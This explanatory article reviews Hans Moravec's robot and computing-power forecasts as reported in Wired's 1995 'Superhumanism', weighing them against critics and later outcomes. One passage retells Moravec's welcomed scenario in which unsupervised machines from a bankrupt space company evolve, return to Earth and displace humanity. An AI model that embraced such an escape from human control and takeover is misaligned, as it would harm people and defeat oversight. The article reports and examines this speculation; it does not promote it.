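# Hans Moravec's robot succession forecasts in Wired's "Superhumanism" (1995)

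## The 1995 article and the claims it makes

In October 1995 Wired published *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's profile of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec expected robots to match human beings by about 2040 and, at some later point, to displace humanity as the dominant form of life on Earth. He welcomed the prospect because he regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. He also gave Platt forecasts, some with dates, about cleaning robots, employment, copying minds into computers and industry in space.

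### Moravec before the interview

Moravec was 46 when the profile appeared. He had come to Montreal from Austria as a small child. According to his online curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, he built his first robot at ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. In 1971 he joined the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford University, where he spent most of the decade trying to get a wheeled robot, the Stanford Cart, across a room.

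The Cart carried a television camera and had a radio link to a large mainframe computer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979* describes how it worked. The camera slid from side to side to view the same scene from different positions. The program used these views to locate a few dozen corners of objects in three dimensions, then planned a path around them. The Cart drove a short way, stopped, and looked again. Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), reports several successful 20-metre indoor runs, each with three or four swerves and taking about five hours. Outdoors, the Cart got past two obstacles and hit a third, partly because the shadows moved during its slow run. Talking to Platt fifteen years later, Moravec recalled that the Cart took five hours to travel 90 feet (about 27 metres) and arrived three times out of four. That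 distance is somewhat longer than the thesis records, but either figure gives a speed of less than six metres an hour.

In 1980 Moravec moved to Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory. Platt credits him with helping to establish the institute that year, but Carnegie Mellon dates it to 1979 and credits an agreement between two of its professors, Raj Reddy and Angel Jordan, and the president of Westinghouse, Tom Murrin. *Introducing Carnegie-Mellon University's Robotics Institute* (Fox, Bartel and Moravec, 1981) gave the institute's purpose as research on "seeing, thinking robots" and the transfer of the results to industry.

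In 1984 Moravec replaced his robot's expensive cameras with ten-dollar ultrasonic range finders from Polaroid, and had the program map the space around the robot instead of picking out individual objects. To his surprise, the new machine navigated reliably and fairly fast. By 1995 he was a research professor and had just finished a $700,000 Office of Naval Research project on interpreting sensor data. His immediate goal was a domestic robot that could find its way around a cluttered home. He put the best robots of the day at the level of an insect.

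Moravec developed his long-range forecasts alongside this work. Harvard University Press published his book *Mind Children* in October 1988. According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec plotted the history of computing power on a curve and compared it with an estimate for the human brain. He thought the curve led to a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny," as he wrote in a passage of the book reprinted in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*.

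Moravec was already using the date 2040 by 1990, five years before the Wired article. His curriculum vitae lists a debate with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in New York that May, titled "It's 2040, Do You Know What Your Children Are?", and a lecture in Glasgow that September called "Robot Evolution 2000:2040." Platt noticed that Moravec's position was well rehearsed. Moravec seemed bored by the near future of robotics but brightened when the conversation turned to robots with human traits.

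### How Platt reported him

Platt wrote science articles and science fiction, including *The Silicon Man*, and often contributed to Wired. He visited Moravec in his office and typed on a laptop while Moravec talked. Moravec took about an hour to lay out his vision, from cleaning robots to the end of the human era.

Platt admires Moravec but challenges him. He asks whether Moravec expects too much progress in a few decades, how an economy can flourish when nobody earns a wage, and what will stop robot-run companies from cheating on their taxes. When Platt objects that the arrangement sounds unstable, Moravec agrees and says everything will depend on how people create it. Moravec is brisker about people who want no part of such progress, saying "they'll get used to it!" Platt also brings in outside critics, including the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the mathematician Roger Penrose.

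The form of "Superhumanism" makes it hard to hold Moravec to his forecasts. The article mixes quotes from him with Platt's summaries of what he said and passages where Platt seems to be making the case himself. A paragraph on how a corporation might automate itself, from the assembly line up to the management, has no attribution.

Later readers have sometimes confused Platt's words with Moravec's. Elon University's database of early predictions, for example, lists Moravec as the source of a passage Platt wrote, in which robots share what they learn and soon know more than any person could. The passage may well reflect what Moravec told Platt, but the text doesn't show whether it does.

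### The ideas the forecasts rest on

Moravec measured computers in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a very small piece of work, such as adding two 10-digit numbers, the example he gives in *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 Scientific American article. Robotics researchers of the 1970s and 1980s had about one MIPS to work with.

Moravec was hopeful because the price of computing was falling steadily. Platt puts the first IBM personal computers, from 1981, at 0.3 MIPS and a Pentium machine of 1995 at 200. Speed had therefore grown by a factor of nearly 700 in fourteen years, doubling roughly every eighteen months, in machines an office or a household could buy. Moravec thought his robot for the year 2000 would need 500 MIPS on board, which at that pace was about two years away. Price mattered as much as speed, since a cleaning robot that needed a supercomputer would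 be too expensive to sell. By 1999 he could point to a $1,600 Apple laptop that ran at more than 500 MIPS.

Human equivalence, the point at which a machine matches human performance, can mean equal computing power or equal ability. A computer could equal the brain in computing power, the amount of basic processing it does each second, before anyone has written the software to make it do what a person does. "As smart as we are" refers to ability. But when Moravec tells Platt that he once expected human equivalence by the mid-1980s from an array of cheap microcomputers, he is talking about computing power. He later reworked that estimate by comparing the human retina with computer vision programs.

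Moravec had a reason for tying his forecasts of capable machines to computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that the Stanford mainframe was hopelessly slow even for simple stereo vision, which convinced him that the field was short of computing power. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, a forecast of computing power is little help in predicting when capable machines will arrive.

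A universal robot is a mass-produced robot that does many jobs by running different programs. *The Universal Robot*, Moravec's paper for a 1993 NASA conference, proposed that such robots could do in the physical world what personal computers do with data. Platt compares them to a Nintendo console, since changing the cartridge would switch the robot from changing a car's oil to patrolling the grounds. Moravec expected four generations, about ten years apart, starting around 2010. The navigating robot of 2000 comes before the first generation. The article gives no date for the fourth, but the spacing puts it around 2040.

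Mind uploading means transferring a person's mind to a computer by copying what the brain's neurons do. In the version Platt retells, a robot surgeon works down through the brain of a conscious patient, simulating each layer before removing it, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a machine. The idea still has followers. *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) opens with a Silicon Valley host telling dinner guests who worked in AI that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload themselves instead.

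### The forecasts, one by one

The table lists the main forecasts in Platt's article, with the dated ones first. The last column shows what Platt quoted and what he paraphrased.

| Date given | Forecast | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Robots find their way around cluttered places without markers or expert installation | Platt's paraphrase |
| Around 2010 | First-generation universal robots repair cars, clean bathrooms and do factory assembly | Moravec, quoted, including the date |
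| 2020 | Second-generation robots learn from their own performance | Platt's paraphrase; Moravec quoted on how the learning works |
| 2030 | Third-generation robots plan ahead by simulating what they might do | Platt's paraphrase of the date; Moravec quoted on the simulation |
| Around 2040 | No job remains that people do better than robots | Moravec, quoted, including the date |
| 2040 | Robots are as smart as people | Platt's paraphrase |
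| Undated | A surgeon robot transfers a human mind to a machine | Platt's paraphrase; Moravec quoted on the final step |
| Undated | Robot industry spreads into space | Platt's paraphrase; Moravec quoted on what happens when a parent company fails |
| Undated | Machines from space take over the Earth | Platt's paraphrase; Moravec quoted on humanity not lasting long |
| Undated | Machines re-create human civilization in simulation | Moravec, quoted |

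One of the two entries for 2040, "No job that people can do better than robots," is a direct quotation, including the date. A single occupation in which people still do better would refute the claim.

The statement that robots will be "as smart as we are" is in Platt's words. In the body of the article, he writes that Moravec believes "we can have" such robots by 2040, which is a claim about what is achievable. The summary under the headline makes the stronger claim that robots "will become" that smart. Elon University classifies the sentence from the body as a paraphrase and the one about jobs as a partial quote, a distinction worth keeping when citing the article.

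The article gives no date for succession (the replacement of humanity by intelligent machines), uploading, or the expansion into space. Its headline summary predicts human-level robots by 2040 and continues "And then they'll displace us," which makes displacement seem to follow directly. Platt does give an order of events. Companies move some of their operations off the planet, one of them goes out of business and leaves its machines unsupervised, and those machines evolve and eventually spread back toward Earth. He writes that the machines will use up the local materials "in a short period of time," but that period starts with the bankruptcy, which has no date. Uploading is not part of this sequence. The closest thing to a deadline is Platt's remark that Moravec wants technology to transform human beings "within our lifetimes."

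In conversation, Moravec makes two smaller claims that are easier to check than most of his larger ones. He says that "in the next decade" people will be choosing whether to buy a housecleaning robot, which points to about 2005. He also says that unemployment in Europe has reached around 15 percent and that this will essentially never reverse. He gives no date for the second claim, but a lasting fall in unemployment would refute it.

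### At least 50 percent

Platt reports that Moravec rated his projection of the future as at least 50 percent probable. This is the only probability in the article, and Platt paraphrases it instead of quoting Moravec. It is also unclear what the estimate covers. The sentence follows a passage about people whom robots have made permanently unemployable and leads into the remark about European unemployment. Moravec may have meant only the end of human work, or he may equally have meant everything he had described that afternoon, including simulated civilizations.

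Even with the scope settled, Moravec's forecast of "at least 50 percent" would be hard to score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of exactly 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, while a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Moravec's wording is compatible with both forecasts, so a later reader cannot work out how much credit or blame he should get.

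The figure would be a stronger claim if Moravec meant that all six dated forecasts in the table would come true on time. For the joint probability to be one half, each forecast would need an average probability of about 89 percent, given that the earlier ones had come true. That would be a confident forecast, and a missed deadline in 2000 or 2010 would count heavily against it. If he meant only the general direction of events, a robot that arrived ten years late would hardly matter. Platt does not record which he meant.

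A reader in December 2026 can score each dated claim separately by whether the predicted event happened and, if so, how late. The deadlines of 2000, 2010 and 2020 have passed, but those of 2030 and 2040 have not. The undated claims can't be scored for lateness because they have no deadline. Moravec did not hold rigidly to the 2040 date. In July 2000, he gave a talk to high school students at Carnegie Mellon titled "Robot mass market by 2010, full intelligence by 2050."

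## The computing-power forecast behind the 2040 date

When Platt asked whether he was squeezing too much progress into a few decades, Moravec described his earlier miscalculations. He had first expected computers to reach human equivalence in computing power in the mid-1980s, but he had been too optimistic about how fast they would improve. Around 1978 he calculated more carefully and decided it would take another twenty years and a supercomputer. Then he collected 100 data points on past computers, added the comparison with the retina, and "plotted it all out." His other writings forecast when hardware of a given power would reach a given price, and from 1988 on the dates for cheap hardware fall about a decade or more before 2040.

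### A millionfold gap

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec gave two arguments that the computers available to AI researchers were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system. The standard machine, the PDP-10, ran at about one MIPS.

Moravec began with vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. He estimated that the visual cortex is a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as picking out edges. By that estimate, the cortex performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each covering a million-point image. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure about tenfold because a program doesn't have to apply every operation to every part of a picture.

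Moravec based his estimate for the whole brain on its neurons. He assumed 40 billion of them, each either firing or not and able to change a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10's maximum was 27 million bits a second.

In a less technical version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec estimated the cost of human-equivalent computing power. A $1,000 microcomputer was by then almost as powerful as a PDP-10, so the million needed for human equivalence would cost $1 billion. He expected computing costs to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would reduce the total to $1 million.

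His other 1978 forecast, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, predicted slower progress. He estimated that 10,000 of the fastest scientific computers, at $10 million each, would match a human being. If costs fell tenfold every five years, a single $10 million machine would be enough by the twenty-first century. This fits the "another 20 years" he recalled for Platt.

Moravec's forecasts later slipped partly because he changed his assumption about who would pay for the computing power. In his 2004 account of his predictions, he recalls that he first imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, linking a million microprocessors for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he saw that no such project was coming, and by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI looked unlikely. He then began to ask when an ordinary buyer could afford the power, which would take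 longer because prices had to fall further.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, responded to the 1976 essay in a one-page note, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). His position was less absolute than Moravec later made it sound. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He thought existing computers could achieve it if people programmed them well enough. But he also wrote that the shortest path "may well include the million-fold increase" Moravec wanted.

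Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false." His best objection was that if the brute-force method existed, Moravec could demonstrate it slowly on a PDP-10. By Moravec's own figures, that machine could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, just under two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time. The laboratory's next machine would need about nine hours.

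Moravec's work on the Stanford Cart gave him a partial answer. His program took several minutes to process each frame, and he often needed tens of images to tell whether a change had helped. Many ideas he wanted to try would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100. Fast computers would therefore help researchers find the right program, even if nobody yet knew what it was. This claim is weaker than the one McCarthy attacked, and more defensible.

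### The retina extrapolation

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the estimate for his book *Mind Children*. He based it on the retina because biologists understood it fairly well and robot vision programs did similar work. He set out the calculation most clearly in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

The retina processes an image of about a million points roughly ten times a second, detecting edges and motion. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

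The 1988 figure was 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec started from the same billion for the retina but, by his 2004 account, scaled up by the number of neurons. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The switch explains why the figure rose but doesn't fully account for the size of the increase. The 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would yield only one trillion operations a second, so he must have used a larger ratio to get 10 trillion.

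Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each, so its chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought Garry Kasparov, whom the machine narrowly beat in 1997, could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the match gives his estimate little support.

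The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned the method in the peer commentary published with the paper. He pointed out that the retina is flat, specialised and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He based his own rough estimate on cortical columns, groups of about 100 neurons. He assumed 100 million columns joined by 100 trillion links, each carrying 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

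Moravec replied that counting signals was the wrong approach, since "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." His own 1976 estimate had counted neurons switching. By 1998 he allowed only 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed that efficient programs could imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

Later estimates of the computing power needed remain uncertain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 floating-point operations a second, ten times Moravec's 1998 figure, would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 would be needed at under 10 percent.

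A tenfold underestimate of the computing power required delays the forecast date by only a little over three years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, and by almost seven if it doubles every two years. Moravec could therefore raise his requirement tenfold between 1988 and 1998 and still expect a $1,000 computer to meet it by 2030.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Later accounts disagree about the predictions in *Mind Children*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quotes the book's prediction in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec wrote that if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would have the required power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. In 2004, Moravec recalled a figure of $10,000 and gave the date as "about 2020 or 2030." The book's wording should take precedence over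 his later recollection.

| Written | Power thought necessary | Machine | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | About 1 million MIPS | $1 million array of microcomputers | Within about ten years | Missed; still about $1 billion in 1990 |
| 1978 | About 1 million MIPS | $10 million supercomputer | By the twenty-first century | Roughly met by 1998 |
| 1988 | 10 million MIPS | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
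| 1988 | 10 million MIPS | $1,000 personal computer | 2030 | Met by 2025, counting floating-point operations |
| 1998 | 100 million MIPS | $1,000 computer | 2020s | About half the power for $1,000 in 2025, on the same count |

Moravec's own price data are enough to judge the first three forecasts. He put one MIPS at $1,000 in 1990, so a million MIPS would have cost $1 billion, a thousand times his forecast. By 1998 the largest supercomputers did a few million MIPS for tens of millions of dollars, close to his second forecast of 1978, but by then he had raised the computing power he thought necessary a hundredfold. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second.

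The Wired article's forecast of a 500-MIPS processor was safer, since speed only had to grow two and a half times in five years. The 1999 Apple laptop exceeded 500 MIPS on schedule.

Moravec's forecasts for brain-scale machines depended on the falling cost of computing. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Computing power had doubled every two years from the 1950s through the 1970s and every eighteen months in the 1980s, and was doubling every year when he wrote. He expected that pace to continue or increase.

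Growth in computing speed slowed for ordinary processors. A later revision of *Rise of the Robots* cites a $1,099 MacBook at about 10,000 MIPS, twenty times the speed of the 1999 laptop. Apple introduced the MacBook in 2006, so at least seven years separate the two machines. Doubling every year for seven years would have multiplied the speed by 128.

Graphics chips made up the difference. Nvidia's RTX 5080 card went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999. Its 10,752 cores can each do a multiplication and an addition about 2.6 billion times a second, for a peak of roughly 56 trillion floating-point operations a second. The RTX 5090, at $1,999, reaches about 105 trillion. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the RTX 5090 costs about $1,000 in 1998 dollars and meets Moravec's target several years before 2030, although neither card's price includes the rest of the computer.

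This wrongly treats a floating-point operation as an instruction. An instruction can be any basic step, such as fetching a number from memory, comparing two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. A floating-point operation is arithmetic on numbers that may have fractional parts. One instruction on a graphics chip can start the same arithmetic on dozens of numbers at once, so the chip performs many more operations than instructions.

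Counting instructions gives a far lower total. A sixteen-core desktop processor that runs at 5 billion cycles a second and completes four instructions per cycle in each core reaches 320,000 MIPS. That is about one three-hundredth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

The higher count is fair for some kinds of work. Graphics cards are very well suited to the retina's job of applying the same test at a million points, and to neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions. A program in which each step depends on the one before gains much less from a graphics card. Moravec knew this problem from Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess but only a thousand for anything else.

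### Whether power brings intelligence

Moravec claimed at the start of his 1998 paper that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster hardware. His main evidence was that most AI programs ran at about one MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became vastly cheaper in that period, but AI budgets per researcher shrank just as fast. Once the available power began to rise, machines started to read text, recognise speech and steer vans.

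In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that Moravec had picked convenient examples. Hanson noted that many AI researchers had avoided chess, speech and image analysis because progress in those fields seemed limited by computing speed. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge instead, and Hanson argued that Moravec had given no reason to expect faster machines to solve those problems. He also asked whether Moravec would fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

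Moravec used a simple model to show the tradeoff between researchers and computers. A thousand researchers start with 100-MIPS workstations, and if computing power doubles every year, they reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If all but ten were fired and the savings spent on computers, the remaining researchers would have that power in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. He thus conceded that AI needs trial and error as well as computing power, and his curve measured only computing power.

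In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, argues that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first, and Yudkowsky thinks ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. He is also confident that a skilled designer could build a human-level mind with less computation than the brain uses, because chips can perform billions of sequential steps per second, while neurons can perform a few hundred at most.

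His essay is an invented dialogue in which Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. Christiano objected that this misreads the book, which gives 2010 as the date for a supercomputer with enough power. He took Moravec to mean roughly 2010 to 2030, with wide error bars. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed the book and found predictions of human-equivalent power in a personal computer within forty years and machines that surpass people in every important way within fifty.

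Moravec did give the 2010 date that Yudkowsky cites, but he gave it in 1978, and Yudkowsky attaches it to the wrong argument. In *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec noted that evolution took roughly 300 million years for each step from the first neurons to worms, then to simple vertebrates, then to humans. Technology had gone from electronic switching in 1920 to computers in 1950 and would reach semi-intelligent machines by 1980, so "truly smart machines" ought to follow by 2010. Yudkowsky's point about the missing inputs doesn't depend on the date.

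Christiano used chess to measure how much hardware and software each contribute to performance, comparing Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms could have won that championship at about a fiftieth of the computing cost, and modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over a thousand. When he set the target at the 2015 standard of play, software looked far more important, because the old program could hardly reach that level with any amount of computing power. Faster hardware improves a method's performance only up to a limit, and going further requires a better method.

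Running a mind and training one also take different amounts of computing. By Moravec's 1998 estimate, a person performs about 10^23 operations in thirty years of learning. A $1,000 brain-scale machine that learned no more efficiently would also need thirty years, while one a thousand times as powerful would need eleven days. Moravec recognized this difference and expected factories to train robot minds on supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own computer, and copy the results into every robot. But his $1,000 target covers only the machine that runs the mind.

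Ajeya Cotra based her 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy largely on what it would take to train a neural network the size of a brain with the algorithms of the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, which is later than Moravec's date of 2040.

Moravec also misjudged what people would pay. In a 1998 paper, he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to develop one artificial human when real ones were plentiful and cheap. He concluded that AI research would have to wait for prices to fall. Companies have since spent billions on computers for AI because a system trained once at great expense can be copied to any number of machines, a point Moravec made in the same paper.

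The writer Gwern Branwen has made the strongest claims for Moravec's record. In his 2020 essay on the *scaling hypothesis*, the view that neural networks become more intelligent with more computing power, he wrote that Moravec's forecasts "are holding up." He credits Moravec with expecting cheap insect-level systems in the 2010s, although in 1998 Moravec had already rated a van with a 100-MIPS computer as the equal of a housefly. Branwen's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list he generated with an AI prompt, calls the 1988 price forecast "remarkably accurate." That is fair if computing power is measured in floating-point operations, and by that measure the hardware, if anything, arrived early.

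Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher, came to a similar view after a simpler system trained with far more compute outperformed his carefully designed methods in 2021. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) reprints his account, but the blog's author disagrees, considering computing power necessary but not sufficient and language models a limited architecture. Albanie's experience supports Moravec's claim that more computing power can substitute for clever design, but it doesn't show that brain-scale hardware is enough, since the new systems also needed training methods and data that Moravec's curve didn't include.

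### Why 2040?

Platt's article gives no reason for the date beyond the plotted curve. Blair likewise presents 2040 as the result of extrapolating the curve in *Mind Children*. But the book predicts that the hardware will be available in a $1,000 computer by 2030, and the 1998 paper predicts this for the 2020s.

A pessimistic reading of the curve can give a date close to 2040. Personal computers ran at a little over 100 MIPS in 1997, and reaching the brain figure would take a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings. One doubling a year gives 2017, one every eighteen months gives 2027, and one every two years gives 2037. Moravec believed computing power was then doubling every year, so he is unlikely to have chosen the date this way.

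More probably he was allowing time for development after the hardware arrived. *Mind Children* describes a future robot working alongside people "in half a century," which from 1988 means 2038. The last of the four robot generations is due at about the same time. Moravec told Hanson in 1998 that he expected a growing robot industry to supply the experiments and data that human-level machines would need, and an industry takes decades to grow. He did not make that argument to Platt, and he never said how long the delay would be. In *Communications of the ACM*, Moravec (2003) predicted human-scale intelligence only "before 2050."

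## The robot generations of 2000 to 2040 and the end of human work

Moravec tied each robot generation to one new ability, an amount of computing power, and an animal with a brain of roughly that power. Platt's article gives the abilities and the dates. Moravec's February 1995 paper, *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, gives the computing power and the animals, and assigns each generation a decade instead of a single date. It places the robots that Platt dates to "around 2010" in 2000–2010, and those he dates to 2040 in 2030–2040. Platt's dates are the latest the paper allows, so judging Moravec by them gives his forecasts the most time to come true.

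| Date in Wired | Computing power | Comparable animal | New ability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 500 MIPS | Smallest fish | Finds its way without markers | Reached industry about 2005 |
| 2010 | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile | Does many kinds of chore with an arm | Missed; no robot on sale does this reliably |
| 2020 | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal | Learns from reward and punishment | Missed in household robots; software did it by 2017 |
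| 2030 | 1 million MIPS | Primate | Plans by simulating the world | Not yet due; in development |
| 2040 | 30 million MIPS | Human | Reasons, and does every job better than people | Not yet due |

### 2000: navigation without markers

Industrial mobile robots of the mid-1990s followed wires under the floor or looked for markers on walls and ceilings. Moravec told Platt about a hospital linen robot that missed a marker and fell down a flight of stairs. He wanted robots to map the space around them instead. Cameras on the robot would take 500-by-500-pixel pictures from slightly different positions, and a program would use the differences between the pictures to calculate distances. It would enter the results in a three-dimensional grid of about 100 by 100 by 100 cells.

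Each of those million cells keeps a running tally of the evidence that something occupies it. One bad reading does little harm because later readings outweigh it, whereas Moravec's earlier robots could misidentify an object and drive into a wall. The program had to update the map every second because Moravec thought a robot could not safely move any longer than that without looking.

By 1996, Moravec's laboratory had a program that mapped a room in centimetre detail, according to his *Robots, After All* (2003). Making a commercial product was harder, because customers had rejected earlier robots that worked flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or rolled over an employee's foot. Moravec found that customers would forgive a failure after six months without trouble.

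In August 2003 Moravec wrote that larger transport and service robots still had to follow prearranged routes, so by his own account the forecast for 2000 had failed. He and his partners had founded Seegrid Corporation that February to sell a cart that customers would train by pushing it through the building once. Seegrid dates the commercial release of its 3-D grid software to 2005, five years later than the forecast.

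The idea has lasted, and Seegrid (2026) reports that its vehicles have driven 20 million miles in customers' buildings, including a washing-machine factory where they run day and night among 3,200 workers. The company also reports no recordable safety incident over that distance (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), though both figures are Seegrid's own. Its vehicles now combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by laser. In 2003 Moravec thought laser scanners, which cost $5,000 each and detected objects only in one flat plane, were unlikely to be the final answer.

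Moravec told Platt that once customers could take a robot out of its box and show it a job, the market would grow "easily to hundreds of thousands and beyond." LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) carries an announcement from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, which reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 that moved goods. The count covers only 238 suppliers, so the real total is probably higher. If Moravec meant yearly sales, the market took until the 2020s to reach the size he had in mind.

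Driverless taxis do the same thing in a harder setting. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, the cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. They still fall short of Moravec's description, because Waymo prepares detailed maps of a city before it opens there. They also make mistakes, and California barred them from freeways, also in November 2026, after several entered a construction closure.

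### Robot vacuum cleaners

Moravec's schedule suggested that households would be able to choose between cleaning robots in about 2005, but they could do so by 2002. Electrolux released the Trilobite in 2001, and iRobot released the Roomba in 2002. Fortune (2013) reports that a million Roombas had been sold by 2004.

Moravec was wrong about what the machine would need. AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of artificial intelligence, records that the first Roomba had 512 bytes of working memory and cost a tenth as much as the Trilobite. The most intelligent thing it did was avoid falling down stairs. A flat map of 64 by 64 cells, at one bit per cell, would have filled its memory.

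In 2010, Neato began selling a vacuum cleaner that mapped rooms by laser. Roombas kept bouncing around the house in what looked like a random pattern until 2015, according to *Roomba 980 robot smarter, yet still dumb enough to bash into walls* (Leswing, 2015). That year's $899 model built a map with a camera, according to MIT Technology Review. Robot vacuums therefore reached the mass market before they could map rooms, which counts against Moravec's view that robots had to wait for enough computing power to understand their surroundings.

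He also expected the profits to pay for better robots. In *Robots, After All* he predicted that vacuum cleaners would lead to cleaning robots with arms for dusting, scrubbing and picking things up, and then to larger machines that did many jobs. Manufacturers did make profits, but they mostly used them to build more single-purpose machines. The research firm IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) counts 32.72 million home cleaning robots shipped in 2025. Nearly three-quarters were vacuum cleaners, and the fastest growth was in lawn mowers and window cleaners. Roborock did start selling a vacuum cleaner with a small folding arm that year.

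iRobot, the company that opened the market, didn't get as far as a universal robot. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and proposed handing control to its main Chinese supplier, as Bloomberg's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reports. Robots that physically help people at home remain very rare. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists 536 sales of home-care robots in 2024, among 20.1 million consumer robots.

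### 2010: one robot for many chores

The 2010 robot was supposed to have an arm, sharper sensors and enough general skill to repair a car or clean a bathroom. In his 1991 paper, Moravec pictured a machine of roughly human size and weight, with two or more arms. It would move on wheels because legs used too much power, and each wheel would have about a metre of vertical travel so it could climb stairs. Software companies would write a program for each chore. The robot would not adapt, so if it banged its elbow while chopping beef for a Stroganoff, the owner would have to find it another place to work or beg the manufacturer for a fix.

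Nobody sold such a robot in 2010, and Moravec had already moved the date by then. His *Robots* (2000), the abstract and slides for a talk, gives two sets of dates, and those in the slides are later than those in the abstract.

| Written | Home vacuum cleaner | First universal robots | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | No date | 2000–2010 | 2030–2040 |
| October 1995, to Platt | In the next decade | Around 2010 | 2040 |
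| 1999 | No date | Perhaps by 2010 | Well before 2050 |
| October 2000, abstract | Around 2005 | After 2010 | By mid-century |
| October 2000, slides | 2010 | 2020 | Within half a century |
| 2003 | Mapping models in 2008–2013 | Perhaps by 2020 | Before 2050 |

Over twelve years, Moravec pushed back his forecast for the first universal robots by ten to twenty years and raised his estimate of the computing power they needed from 1,000 to 10,000 MIPS. Laptops reached 10,000 MIPS around 2006, so slow computers can't explain why the robots still had not appeared by 2020.

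International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) puts the number of factory robots in operation in 2025 at 5 million. But robots were already assembling electronics when Moravec wrote in 1991. His new claim was that the same machine could switch from assembling electronics to cleaning a bathroom by changing its program.

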